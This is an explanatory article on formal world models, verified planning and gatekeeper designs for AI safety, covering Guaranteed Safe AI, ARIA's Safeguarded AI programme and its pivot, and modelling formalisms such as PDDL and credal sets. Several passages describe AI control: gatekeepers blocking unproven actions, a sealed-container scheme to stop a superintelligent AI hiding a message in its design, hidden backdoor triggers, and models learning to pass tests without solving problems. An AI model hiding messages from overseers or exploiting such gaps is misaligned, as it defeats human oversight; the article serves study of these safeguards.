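# Formal world models and verified planning for safe AI agents

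## What it means to hold an agent to a formal world model

A formal world model is a mathematical description of which states the world can be in and how actions and events change them, precise enough for a machine to reason about. In one approach to AI safety, an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own) may carry out a plan only after a computer program has proved that the plan is acceptable in every case such a model allows. Engineers already do something like this for narrow systems such as aircraft controllers, and in the 2020s some researchers proposed extending it to much more general AI systems. Because the proof is about the model, it protects people only to the extent that the model matches the world, and many of the approach's difficulties come from this limitation.

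### Testing and proof

Testers usually judge whether a machine is safe by running it under some conditions and inferring how it will behave under others. This inference is reasonable for a car. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2025) points out that an experienced driver can predict from a short drive how a car will manage a steep climb. Testers can't extrapolate software's behavior in the same way. Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it, a condition no test driver would think to try.

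AI systems make the problem worse. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by seventeen researchers, recall that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation and that users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker can also plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect by testing. And test results can go stale. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a human stepping in, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but people may start driving more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. (Even the first half of that is generous: a car that failed once per million miles on average would pass the test more than a third of the time.)

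A proof covers cases nobody has tried. For example, we can prove that the product of two odd numbers is always odd without multiplying every pair. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testers can prove a function correct by trying every input if there are only finitely many. Testers can never try every input to an agent that acts in the open world.

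*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 experiment that applied both methods to one program. Ten AI agents had written a compression library in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. One proof establishes that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. The blogger removed the proofs and had another AI agent attack the code, mostly by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. After 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the unverified code that reads archive files, and the other was in the Lean runtime, the underlying software whose correctness every Lean proof relies on.

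Testing is still useful even where proofs exist. Paulson asked a colleague what remained to test in seL4, a fully verified operating system kernel. The answer included the assumptions behind the proofs, the timing, and whether the verified interface was the one people had wanted.

### The basic terms

In their textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso use the example of a household robot that has to fetch a book from a high shelf.

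A *state* describes the situation at one moment, for example that the book is on the top shelf, the robot is at the door with an empty gripper, and the stool is by the shelf. An *action* is something the robot can do, such as taking the book. A *transition* is the change from one state to the next, here from "book on shelf" to "book in gripper". In the simplest kind of model, a function γ defines all the transitions, with γ(s, a) being the state that results when the robot takes action a in state s. γ(s, a) is undefined when the action is impossible, as when the book is out of reach.

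A *trajectory* is a real or imagined sequence of states and actions over time. For example, the robot is at the door (state), walks to the shelf (action), is at the shelf (state), grasps the book (action), and is holding the book (state).

A *plan* is a set of steps, possibly with branches. For example, a robot's plan might be to go to the shelf, climb the stool and take the book, using a chair if someone has moved the stool. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation, such as "at each junction, follow the signs for the station". Running either one through the model produces trajectories. If the model includes events outside the robot's control, such as a person walking in front of the shelf, a single plan produces many trajectories, and a proof about the plan must cover all of them.

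The *ontology* of a model is the set of objects, properties and relations it includes. For the robot, these might be the stool, the shelves, the books, and the relations "is on" and "is within reach". Ghallab and colleagues observe that planners usually leave out the space the robot's fingers need around the book, because reasoning at that level of detail is slow and the information is often missing. No trajectory in such a model can include a torn cover on the neighbouring book, so no rule written in the model's terms can forbid one.

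### World model, specification, verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues divide the approach into three parts. The *world model* describes how the AI system affects the outside world. The *safety specification* is a formal statement, in the language of the world model, of which trajectories are acceptable or of the maximum acceptable probability of a bad one. The *verifier* is a program that establishes whether a plan or policy meets the specification in every case the world model allows. Ideally it also produces a *certificate*, a mathematical object, such as a proof, that is hard to find but easy to check.

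Their appendix defines this formally. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the agent will observe. It returns a set because the evidence doesn't always determine the probabilities. A specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, which might be the lowest probability across that set that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes this number or, if that is too hard, a range of values for it. The system passes if the result falls inside a permitted region, say above 0.999.

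The specification takes the world model as an input, which is necessary for most safety requirements because they concern outcomes. Some requirements concern only a program's outputs. For example, checking that a program returns a list in alphabetical order requires only the list and the alphabet. But the command "extend the arm forty centimetres" doesn't specify whether a child is standing there, so checking that nobody gets hurt requires a world model to connect the command to its consequences.

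Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a talk for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, describes what happens when designers skip this step. Outcomes that involve people are hard to specify, so the designers specify internal behaviour instead. They end up proving that the system will raise the voltage on a certain line by three volts, when everyone wanted a system that launches a missile only if the attack is real.

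The agent can stay a black box in this scheme because the verifier examines what the agent proposes to do. This is attractive if the world is easier to describe than the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of chess, whose rules are much simpler than any policy that plays it well. They concede that whether this holds in other domains is an empirical question. Chess is a favorable case because people wrote its rules and the rules are complete.

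### Keeping facts apart from wishes

*Descriptive* statements say what happens or could happen. *Normative* statements say what is acceptable or wanted. "If the robot pulls out the book, the vase beside it may fall" is descriptive, and "the vase must not break" is normative. (Ghallab and colleagues use "descriptive" for a different contrast, between a model of what an action brings about and an "operational" model of how to perform it.)

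This approach puts descriptive content in the world model and normative content in the specification. Dalrymple, writing as davidad, had set out this division two years earlier in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). He proposed learning the model from scientific data and eliciting wishes from the people with a stake in the result. He also wanted AI services to search for trajectories that people would find "descriptively very surprising" or would strongly disapprove of.

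The difference between a wrong model and an incomplete specification matters when someone has to fix the problem. If a trajectory shows a book floating off the shelf into the robot's gripper, the outcome may be unobjectionable, but it is not believable, so the fault is in the model. A trajectory in which the robot stands on the piano to reach the book is believable, but the specification is missing a rule against it. If a reviewer responds to the first trajectory by adding a rule against floating books, the model's physics stays wrong and it will still predict that cups can float.

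The two sides aren't fully independent, though, because people have to write their wishes in the model's vocabulary. A change to the ontology can therefore force them to revise the specification too. Davidad allowed for this in his design.

### Modelling, planning and acting

The same proposal makes a further separation, between learning a world model, planning against it, and acting in real time. The familiar example is MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. Nobody gave MuZero the rules of the games. It consists of three learned functions:

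- a representation function, which turns what the program observes, such as a Go board, into an array of numbers called a hidden state
- a dynamics function, which takes a hidden state and an imagined move and returns the next hidden state and any immediate reward
- a prediction function, which takes a hidden state and estimates which moves are promising and how the game will turn out

MuZero plans by chaining these together to simulate many continuations, 800 for each search in board games. It then plays a move drawn from the results, observes the real board, and searches again. It learns from stored records of its own games. It matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on a standard collection of 57 Atari games.

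MuZero shows that a system can keep its model distinct from its planner and still be very strong. But as davidad acknowledged, its makers did not train the model to be interpretable in any way. Training adjusts all three functions together, solely to predict rewards, outcomes and good moves, so the model does not separate facts about the world from the system's goals. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it", and it can omit anything that does not affect the score. A safety rule about something omitted would have nothing in the model to refer to.

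Later researchers examined what MuZero's model had learned. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained an additional network to turn the model's hidden states back into pictures of the game. In Go and Gomoku, the pictures stayed accurate for a few imagined moves but had blurred by the twentieth. The errors were worse in three Atari games, especially for small moving objects such as the ball or the ghosts. MuZero still played well because its search corrected for many of the errors. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found that the model predicted rewards less accurately the further a policy departed from the one that had generated the training data. MuZero can still plan with this model partly because its search favours moves that its policy already rates as likely, for which the model is more accurate.

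This weakness is tolerable in a game-playing program, but a proof has to hold in every case the model allows. An agent that searches for new plans will propose some that look nothing like the training data, and the certificate for such a plan would rely on the model where He and colleagues found it weakest.

Jie Zou (2026) notes in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that designers build many of today's AI "world models" to predict, and usually leave operating assumptions, causal dependencies and safety limits outside the model. A predictive model may capture that collisions are more common in poor visibility. A safety engineer also needs to know what happens to a particular vehicle when visibility drops or a sensor degrades, and whether the original safety case still applies.

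### How far a proof reaches

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The officers who assessed the threat judged an attack implausible, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Smith sees no reason to think that a proof of the program's correctness would have prevented the alarm. The program behaved correctly according to its model, which did not include the moon rising.

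He pictures a computer on the left, the world on the right, and a model in between. A correctness proof covers only the left-hand relation, because it shows that a program agrees with a specification when both are written in the model's terms. He thought "relative consistency" was a more honest name for this than "correctness". Simulation has the same limit, because it also runs on a model. In 1985 he said that there was no theory of the right-hand relation, between model and world. Small mismatches between the two are common. For example, some traffic lights detect vehicles by their metal, and a bicycle doesn't contain enough to trigger them.

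Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong, but they argue that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world and that a formal model at least lets others examine and dispute them. They also show how to adjust a guarantee for error in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that lower bound is about 99 percent for a ten-step plan and about 37 percent for a thousand-step plan.

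That calculation is useful to anyone who knows ε. But writing down assumptions exposes only the ones somebody thought of, and the designers at Thule would not have listed the moon. Whether people can find such gaps before an agent acts on them is the hardest practical question for this approach.

All proposals of this kind involve much the same tasks in much the same order. Designers choose a mathematical form for the model, which determines what kinds of uncertainty it can represent, and then build it. They test the model, in part by looking for plans that pass the check but describe events no informed person would have expected. Then they define what counts as safe, and a verifier tries to prove that a plan meets that definition. Finally, the agent has to carry out the plan in a world that may differ from the model, and the people who depend on the agent have to judge how much assurance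 the guarantee provided.

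## The main proposals and what became of them

The main proposals differ in who would do this work and in what the rest of the world would have to accept. David Dalrymple published one of them, the Open Agency Architecture, under the name davidad in 2022. It grew into Safeguarded AI, a £59m British government programme. The programme has since changed direction, partly because AI improved faster than Dalrymple expected and the international agreement he had counted on came to look unlikely.

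### The Open Agency Architecture

Davidad wanted to end what he called the acute risk period, roughly the years in which someone could cause a global catastrophe with powerful AI, without building a system that was just as dangerous. Many AI services and human reviewers would share the work:

1. An agenda-setting system helps human representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation.
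2. AI services called modellers write descriptive models of the world and build them up into a formal ontology that people can review. Some of these services look for surprising trajectories.
3. A version-control system records each change to the model, who has reviewed it, and where reviewers defer to each other or agree to disagree.
4. AI services called elicitors help people express their wishes in the model's language. Some look for trajectories that satisfy the stated wishes but that people would strongly disapprove of.
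5. A second version-control system keeps track of the wishes and adapts them when the model underneath them changes.
6. A reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error, searches for policies that do well under various weightings of those wishes.
7. A verified simulator gives that search pessimistic forecasts. It works out how the current policy could go wrong, and its method comes with a formal guarantee.
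8. A bargaining solver calculates what each stakeholder would gain from each policy. It picks one that nobody could improve for themselves without making someone else worse off.
9. In a review process, stakeholders read reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, and then decide together whether to deploy.
10. The deployed policy makes decisions at a coarse level. It hands jobs that need fast perception to short-lived policies with narrow tasks, and it relies on a large group of estimators to tell it what state the world is in.

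Davidad based this on four hypotheses. *Scientific sufficiency* is the claim that people can train a purely descriptive model accurate enough, about enough of the world, to end the acute risk period, and that a group of humans can understand the model as fully as they understand existing science. He wanted the model to use credal sets, which are convex sets of probability distributions, wherever the evidence doesn't determine a single distribution.

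*Deontic sufficiency* concerns the safety specification. It is the claim that there is a list of trajectory features, all understandable to humans, such that keeping every feature near zero makes humanity's survival very likely. Keeping them there must also be possible with technology that science can provide.

According to the *model-checking feasibility* hypothesis, a formally verified program could put high-confidence bounds on how a trained policy performs in the model. Powerful AI could speed up this checker but could not make its answer wrong. The method would have to be ready early enough for a sufficiently strong coalition to prefer switching to it.

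In the last hypothesis, *time-bounded optimisation*, davidad argued that an agent pursuing its goals only up to a fixed date can perform well without locking in an outcome that later generations can't undo. He was "pretty confident" of this and suggested a limit of some decades for the top-level policy.

He also thought that if any hypothesis was false, people would find out before deployment, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is plausible for model checking, where a failed proof is visible, but less so for scientific sufficiency, because a model can leave out something important without anyone noticing until a plan is under way, as happened with the rising moon at Thule.

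One commenter on the post tried to reduce the plan to a single theorem. People would write a model covering scales from quantum chemistry to strawberries and plates, and interpret it conservatively as a convex set of models. An untrusted AI would then have to prove that some policy has a high probability, in every model in the set, of putting two strawberries on a plate with no other large-scale effect. The strawberries would have to be identical cell by cell, but not molecule by molecule. The hope is that for any harmful policy, at least one model would predict the harm, so the proof would fail.

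The commenter thought that finding such a policy is about as hard as building and aligning a general AI, and that anything able to find it could also look for loopholes in the theorem. The commenter also said that if the idea works, a toy example should show it working, and reported that davidad agreed and had such a demonstration on his list.

### Safeguarded AI as first planned

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds speculative research, hired Dalrymple to run a programme based on these ideas. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's first thesis, narrowed the target from one policy for the whole planet to particular jobs, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. The programme aimed to show by its end that AI could beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow domain where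 full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

The central idea was a *gatekeeper*, a system that allows an agent's action only if it has been shown to meet a specification. Building one takes three adapted versions of a frontier model (one of the most capable available). The first works with human experts to write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and then the specification. The second searches for proofs that an AI controller stays within the specification, and sends the proof certificates to a small, formally verified checker. Training turns the third into a controller that is easy to verify.

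Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas and set each against a common objection:

| Technical area | Objection | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | A tool with which experts who aren't mathematicians can write models and specifications |
| TA2, Machine Learning | Training AI to satisfy such a specification would be uncompetitive | A learned controller, in simulation, that has proven bounds and outperforms uncertified ones |
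| TA3, Applications | Nobody would use the result | An organisation running one in production |

TA1 was to be open source because Dalrymple pictured it eventually becoming a platform where countries and companies could check certificates from each other's AI systems. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists about twenty theory teams, mostly working on mathematics such as category theory and probabilistic logic. TA2 was to be secret because Dalrymple expected it to yield a recipe for making AI reliably follow any specification, which would help prevent accidents but also help people misuse AI. He therefore wanted one secure institution in the UK to do all of TA2, under a board whose only mission was to keep the benefits well above the risks. For TA3, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine research teams were starting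 work.

Dalrymple asked for applications where scientists already agree on how things work and where small differences in starting conditions don't lead to very different outcomes. The difficulty should be that "there's just a lot of moving parts". Success in such applications wouldn't show how well the method works where the science is disputed.

The thesis also contains a game-theoretic argument for why rivals might adopt all this. Two players each choose between ordinary AI development and a commitment to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. The commitment lasts T years, during which a player earns only a fraction α₀ of what unconstrained AI would bring in. If γ is the annual discount factor, the share of long-run value that survives is

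α = γᵀ + (1 − γᵀ)α₀.

At Dalrymple's discount rate of 5.33 percent, ten years at 16.9 percent leaves a player with about 66 percent of the value. He estimated that people at the time expected something closer to thirty years at 3 percent, which leaves about 23 percent by the same formula.

At 23 percent, the game is a deadlock, in which neither player wants an agreement. At 66 percent, it is a stag hunt, in which each player will cooperate if it expects the other to. A successful programme would therefore change what governments and companies believe about the cost of safety, which could lead to an agreement.

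That conclusion depends on how likely an accident seems under ordinary development. In his appendix, Dalrymple treats an even chance as the "least confident" assumption, but he also varies the probability. As it falls, the stag hunt turns into a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would be better off with an agreement but each gains by breaking it. So the argument weakens if people come to think ordinary AI is fairly safe, regardless of what the proofs can do.

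### Proof-checking hardware and an AI without goals

Two other proposals put the safeguard elsewhere. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed building it into machines. They call a system provably compliant if it provably meets a formal specification, whether it consists of hardware, software, social institutions or a mixture. Their software would carry proofs that it complies. "Provable contracts", running on secure hardware, would permit an action only if it satisfied formal rules, and further contracts would control how anyone could change those rules. A DNA synthesiser built this way might reject an order without a proof that it was allowed.

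The hardware can safely accept a proof from an untrusted source, since even a superintelligent AI can't prove a false theorem. It is hard to prove things about neural networks, so Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI tools could work out what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that a verifier can check. They argued that this is the only way to guarantee control over AI more capable than people.

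Their plan requires someone to write a correct formal rule for each dangerous kind of machine. It also requires nearly everyone to adopt the new machines, because an attacker who can buy an old synthesiser doesn't have to defeat the proofs on a new one. Like the first Safeguarded AI thesis, the plan depends on broad international agreement.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building a "Scientist AI" instead of an agent. It would explain the world without having goals in it. One part would generate theories that could account for the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories and tracking how uncertain the answers are. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the system.

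A Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for somebody else's agent. The agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates how likely that action is to cause harm, and the guardrail blocks it if the estimate is too high. This resembles a gatekeeper, but the estimate comes from a trained network and doesn't need a proof. Dalrymple had widened TA2 to include methods like this when he revised his thesis in 2024. The revision allowed estimates that are guaranteed to become correct only as computation grows without limit, provided that their makers trained them against adversaries.

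An estimate is much easier to produce than a proof, and it doesn't require people to write down the whole model first. But someone has to show that a network trained to predict hasn't also acquired goals, and that its estimates stay accurate for plans unlike anything in its training data. MuZero's learned model was least accurate on such plans.

### The change of course

TA2 was to begin in earnest with a single £18m grant, for which ARIA set an application deadline of 1 October 2025. On 28 November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained why there would be no grant. Dalrymple said in this interview that, for a year, every new frontier model had been more capable than he had expected by then. He now thought that most of the skills TA2 was meant to train into specialised models would soon appear in general ones, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant.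 When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised that this was possible, and quickly agreed.

The agency put the money into tools instead. It had planned TA1 mainly for proofs about control systems in the physical world, but widened it to cover software, computer chips and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's preferred first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control increasingly use.

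ARIA also hoped that AI companies would train their models on the open-source tools. A proof checker gives better feedback than a set of test cases, which a model can learn to pass without solving the problem. In the 2024 plan, Dalrymple had wanted one well-guarded institution to develop AI that is very good at satisfying formal specifications, but he now expected commercial laboratories to do much of that work, with ARIA's help.

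ARIA next changed the programme's applications. It dropped the planned second funding call for physical systems to concentrate on cybersecurity, according to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*. The original aim had been to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI to customers than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA writes that progress since then had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". With powerful models already publicly available, defending computers against them seemed more urgent. ARIA let the existing teams finish. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

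Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it since before its launch, took over as director. In May 2026, Ammann gave two reasons for the new direction in *Safeguarded AI*, a second version of the thesis. The first was that AI had progressed faster than expected, which is why the £18m had moved to tools. The second was that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow" had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient to AI whether or not anyone agreed to use gatekeepers.

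The technical plan gets easier if general models can already write the proofs. But if the strongest AI developers won't adopt gatekeepers, even a perfect gatekeeper leaves everyone exposed to AI that runs without one.

Ammann's thesis has only two technical areas, Tooling and Applications. Applications took the number TA2 from an area that ARIA had already cancelled. Tooling is fully funded, and the programme ends in late 2027. Her starting point is that AI agents now write software much faster than people can check it. She wants large numbers of agents to produce verified code, and a few humans to review the specifications and assumptions on which the proofs depend. The tools don't require blind trust in the agents, but she acknowledges that how much the agents can help still depends on how well aligned and reliable they are. She lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay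 steerable through 2030.

ARIA started the cybersecurity work by offering money to "blue teams", or defenders. ARIA's funding page for *Safeguarded AI* asks each team to build a production-grade component with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, under clearly stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. The teams work in eight-week sprints. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* puts the award at £2.5m to £3.5m per team and adds that a red team will attack the products with AI tools. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay making ARIA's case for the call, put the budget at £20m. By late 2026, ARIA had committed £22m to eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices.

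There is good reason to expect something useful from this. Ammann points to HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. At the time, the effort needed for proofs grew too quickly with the size of the system, an obstacle that AI may remove.

But proofs about software need a much simpler world model. A team verifying a firewall has to describe some code, the hardware it runs on and what an attacker might send, without modelling the weather, electricity demand or how frightened people behave. The eight teams should find out whether AI makes large proofs practical, but probably not whether people can write a trustworthy formal model of a power grid, which is closer to TA1's original goal. Ammann intends to move on to physical systems as the tools mature, and is considering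 another funding call in 2027.

### The premise that failed

In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple said that everything he did from 2022 until 2025 assumed that researchers would develop a safe way to use AI. International coordination would then ensure that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous used it or an equivalent. He no longer thinks this can happen.

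He gives two explanations. The first is a Chinese crash programme, reported by Reuters in late 2025, to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. He argues that whether or not the programme succeeds, China's leaders have enough reason to believe in it that an agreement to slow down no longer looks attractive to them. The second is that people have become less worried. Coordination would be easy if everyone believed that AI carried a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, but he thinks perceived risk has been falling since about 2024.

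This second explanation fits his 2024 model, in which a lower chance of accident is enough to turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. His own estimate of the danger has also fallen, to below 5 percent, because he now expects many AI systems to be well aligned. Someone who still puts the danger at 50 percent could accept his game theory and conclude that governments need persuading. Dalrymple accepts that a serious enough warning could change things, and he thinks China and the United States could still agree to keep the most capable models away from the general public.

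Timing is also a problem. In 2022 he predicted that the work would take five to ten years, which would mean finishing between 2027 and 2032. At least one sceptic thought thirty to sixty years was more likely. He now says that a method for preventing the deployment of dangerous superintelligence would have to be ready already. He hopes instead that aligned AI systems will use the tools to prove things to each other and form a coalition strong enough to contain the rogue ones.

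He hasn't given up on the technical work. Asked to suppose the world did pause, he said people could keep a superintelligent AI in a sealed container for at least another 20 or 30 years and still get useful work out of it, as long as humans could reliably audit what counts as a hazard in each application. The AI would receive problems stated in the language of the world model, such as designing a protective mask with a given weight, cost and efficiency.

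Each problem should have exactly one correct answer. If many designs would be acceptable, the AI could choose one that hides something, such as a message engraved in the surface. So the specification would include a ranked list of perhaps fifty tie-breakers, such as the smoothest shape or the most even curvature, and the AI would have to prove that its design was the single best. It could then only give that answer or refuse.

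This removes the AI's discretion, but it makes the outcome depend more on the specification. If nobody has written down that the mask mustn't shed fibres, the unique best mask may shed them.

Dalrymple guesses that 5 to 12 percent of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify this tightly. In 2024 he wanted the safe route to yield more than 5 percent of unconstrained AI's potential value, so that rivals would find an agreement worthwhile. His guess doesn't show that this threshold can be met, because it is a share of today's economy rather than of AI's future value.

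The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, raised the more basic doubt that relying on a world model seems only to move the uncertainty from the AI to the model. Dalrymple replied that the best scientific theories are short, and that physicists have tested them far beyond the conditions that matter for critical infrastructure. Engineering designs and the proofs about them may be too complicated for anyone to follow, he said, but the assumptions behind them should be just about comprehensible to the scientific community as a whole. He imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing those assumptions with AI's help.

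There is nothing to try this on yet. Most of the programme's work on world models has been theory, including a thesis of several hundred pages that Dalrymple said was due in September 2026. A database for building and checking very large proofs was in early development. Dalrymple expects usable tools for modelling systems such as supply chains and power grids at the end of 2027, when the programme's funding is due to finish.

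## Choosing a mathematical form for the model

The mathematical form of a world model determines what it can express and how hard it is to prove anything about it. Forms that can express more usually make proofs harder. A list of permitted moves is quick to check but leaves out how likely anything is. With a language rich enough to describe physics and crowds, there are questions about the model that no algorithm can answer in every case.

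### A hospital cart

Imagine a self-driving cart that takes medicine from a hospital's pharmacy to a ward. It can drive along a public corridor, where it might hit someone, or ride in a service lift, which is sometimes out of order. A simple model treats each trip as one step, and its states record three things:

- whether the cart is at the pharmacy, at the ward, or stopped in the corridor after a collision
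- whether the medicine is on board
- whether the lift is working

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. The actions are loading, unloading, taking the corridor, taking the lift and waiting.

The probability that a corridor trip ends in a collision is between 0.001 and 0.004. The hospital can't give a narrower range because the risk depends on how crowded the corridor is, and nobody has recorded this. The cart rides alone in the lift, so the model includes no collisions there. Nobody has reliable figures on how often the lift breaks down.

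### Planning languages and ontologies

The simplest option is a planning language such as PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. The modeller gives each action preconditions, which must be true before the action, and effects, which become true or false afterwards:

```
(:action take-corridor
  :precondition (at-pharmacy)
  :effect (and (at-ward) (not (at-pharmacy))))
```

Anything the effects don't mention stays as it was, so medicine that was on board at the pharmacy is still on board at the ward. Checking a finished plan is easy, because a program can go through it step by step. Finding one is harder, since n yes-or-no facts make 2ⁿ possible states, and thirty facts already give about a billion. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a planner that searches such a model for plans that satisfy a safety specification is in effect its own verifier. But classical planners work only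 with yes-or-no facts and actions whose results are certain. In this PDDL model every corridor trip succeeds, so the corridor looks exactly as safe as the lift. (Later extensions of PDDL add numbers, durations and probabilities.)

A formal ontology describes kinds of things and how they relate. Ontologists often write one in a description logic. One logic in this family is the basis of OWL 2, a standard language for publishing ontologies on the web. An ontology for the hospital might contain the rule that any cart carrying a controlled drug needs a locked drawer. Given that morphine is a controlled drug and that cart 3 carries morphine, a reasoning program infers that cart 3 needs a locked drawer, although nobody entered that fact.

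Description logic is better than PDDL at representing general knowledge, but it has no built-in notion of action or time. To check a plan, someone has to describe the situation after each step and test each description separately. Reasoning programs for OWL 2 can in principle always reach an answer, but the worst cases take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the ontology. Reasoning is much faster in restricted versions of the language.

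### Facts that nobody listed

Suppose someone has spilled water in the corridor and nobody has entered this in the model. PDDL makes a *closed-world assumption*, under which any fact not listed as true is false, so the floor counts as dry. OWL 2 makes an *open-world assumption*, under which an unlisted fact may be true or false, so the floor's condition is unknown.

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the closed-world assumption doesn't suit robots, which never perceive everything around them. For example, a metal pot in a running microwave is a spark hazard, but if nobody has recorded what the pot is made of, a closed-world checker concludes that it isn't metal and lets the plan through. The paper's household system, which checks plans written by a language model, can return "unknown" as well as "safe" or "unsafe". When the answer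 is "unknown", it asks the user for the missing fact.

Open-world reasoning is safer but takes more work. Unless somebody states that the floor is dry, the lights are on and the fire doors are open, the answer will always be "unknown" and the cart's plan won't be approved. A reasonable compromise is to close the parts of the model that the hospital controls, such as its list of wards, and leave open whatever the cart has to perceive.

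Neither assumption helps if the ontology doesn't include wet floors, because then even an open-world checker can't report that the answer is unknown.

Probabilistic models usually make a closed-world assumption too, though less obviously, by giving probability zero to any outcome the modeller leaves out. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that trains mostly in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe only because the robot has hardly been there and hasn't met the forklifts that use it. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified.

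### Adding probabilities

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. This probability may depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there, so if the cart's brakes wear out over time, the state has to include how worn they are.

Standard algorithms can find the highest or lowest probability of reaching a bad state in time polynomial in the number of states. But each yes-or-no fact added to the model doubles the number of states, so adding twenty to the cart's twelve states produces more than twelve million. Delgrange concludes that such methods, which exhaustively search an explicit finite model, are impractical for open-ended environments.

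An MDP also requires a single number for the risk in the corridor, and the hospital doesn't have one. An *interval MDP* accepts a range instead, here from 0.001 to 0.004. A *robust MDP* is more general and accepts any specified set of distributions for each action. In both, the verifier assumes the worst distribution in the set. With intervals, it can find this distribution easily by ranking the possible next states from worst to best and giving as much probability as the ranges allow to the worst one, then the next worst, and so on. The calculation remains polynomial in the number of states.

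### Credal sets

The set of distributions in these models is usually convex, which makes it a *credal set* of the kind that davidad's 2022 proposal called for. Convexity means that if distributions P and Q both belong to the set, then so does every mixture λP + (1 − λ)Q with λ between 0 and 1. For a corridor trip, the credal set is

K = { (1 − p, p) : 0.001 ≤ p ≤ 0.004 },

where the first number in each pair is the probability of arriving and the second is the probability of a collision. The lowest probability that any member of K gives to an event is the event's *lower probability*, and the highest is its *upper probability*.

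Dalrymple wants credal sets because they combine two kinds of uncertainty. One is risk, as with a fair die, where the outcome is uncertain but the probabilities are known. The other is *Knightian uncertainty*, where no single probability can be justified. A credal set with one member represents only risk. A set containing every possible distribution represents only Knightian uncertainty, which suits the lift, since nobody knows how often it fails. The corridor needs a set between these extremes. A modeller can use all three kinds of set in one model without inventing any figures.

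This is particularly useful for modelling human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both readable and very accurate, and note that such a model would itself amount to a human-level AI. They suggest listing the things each person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The cart's designers then only have to include the possibility that a visitor will step out of a doorway, without predicting whether it will happen.

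A Bayesian could assign probabilities to the different values of p and average them, but nobody at the hospital can defend those probabilities either. If all values in the range are equally likely, the risk on the next trip is 0.0025, and other probabilities can give a different risk. Credal sets do not require these probabilities, but they can make a verifier too cautious. A verifier that assumes a risk of 0.004 may reject a corridor trip that is acceptable. The proof also covers only the values included in the set. If a fire drill raises the risk to 0.01, a proof based on K no longer applies.

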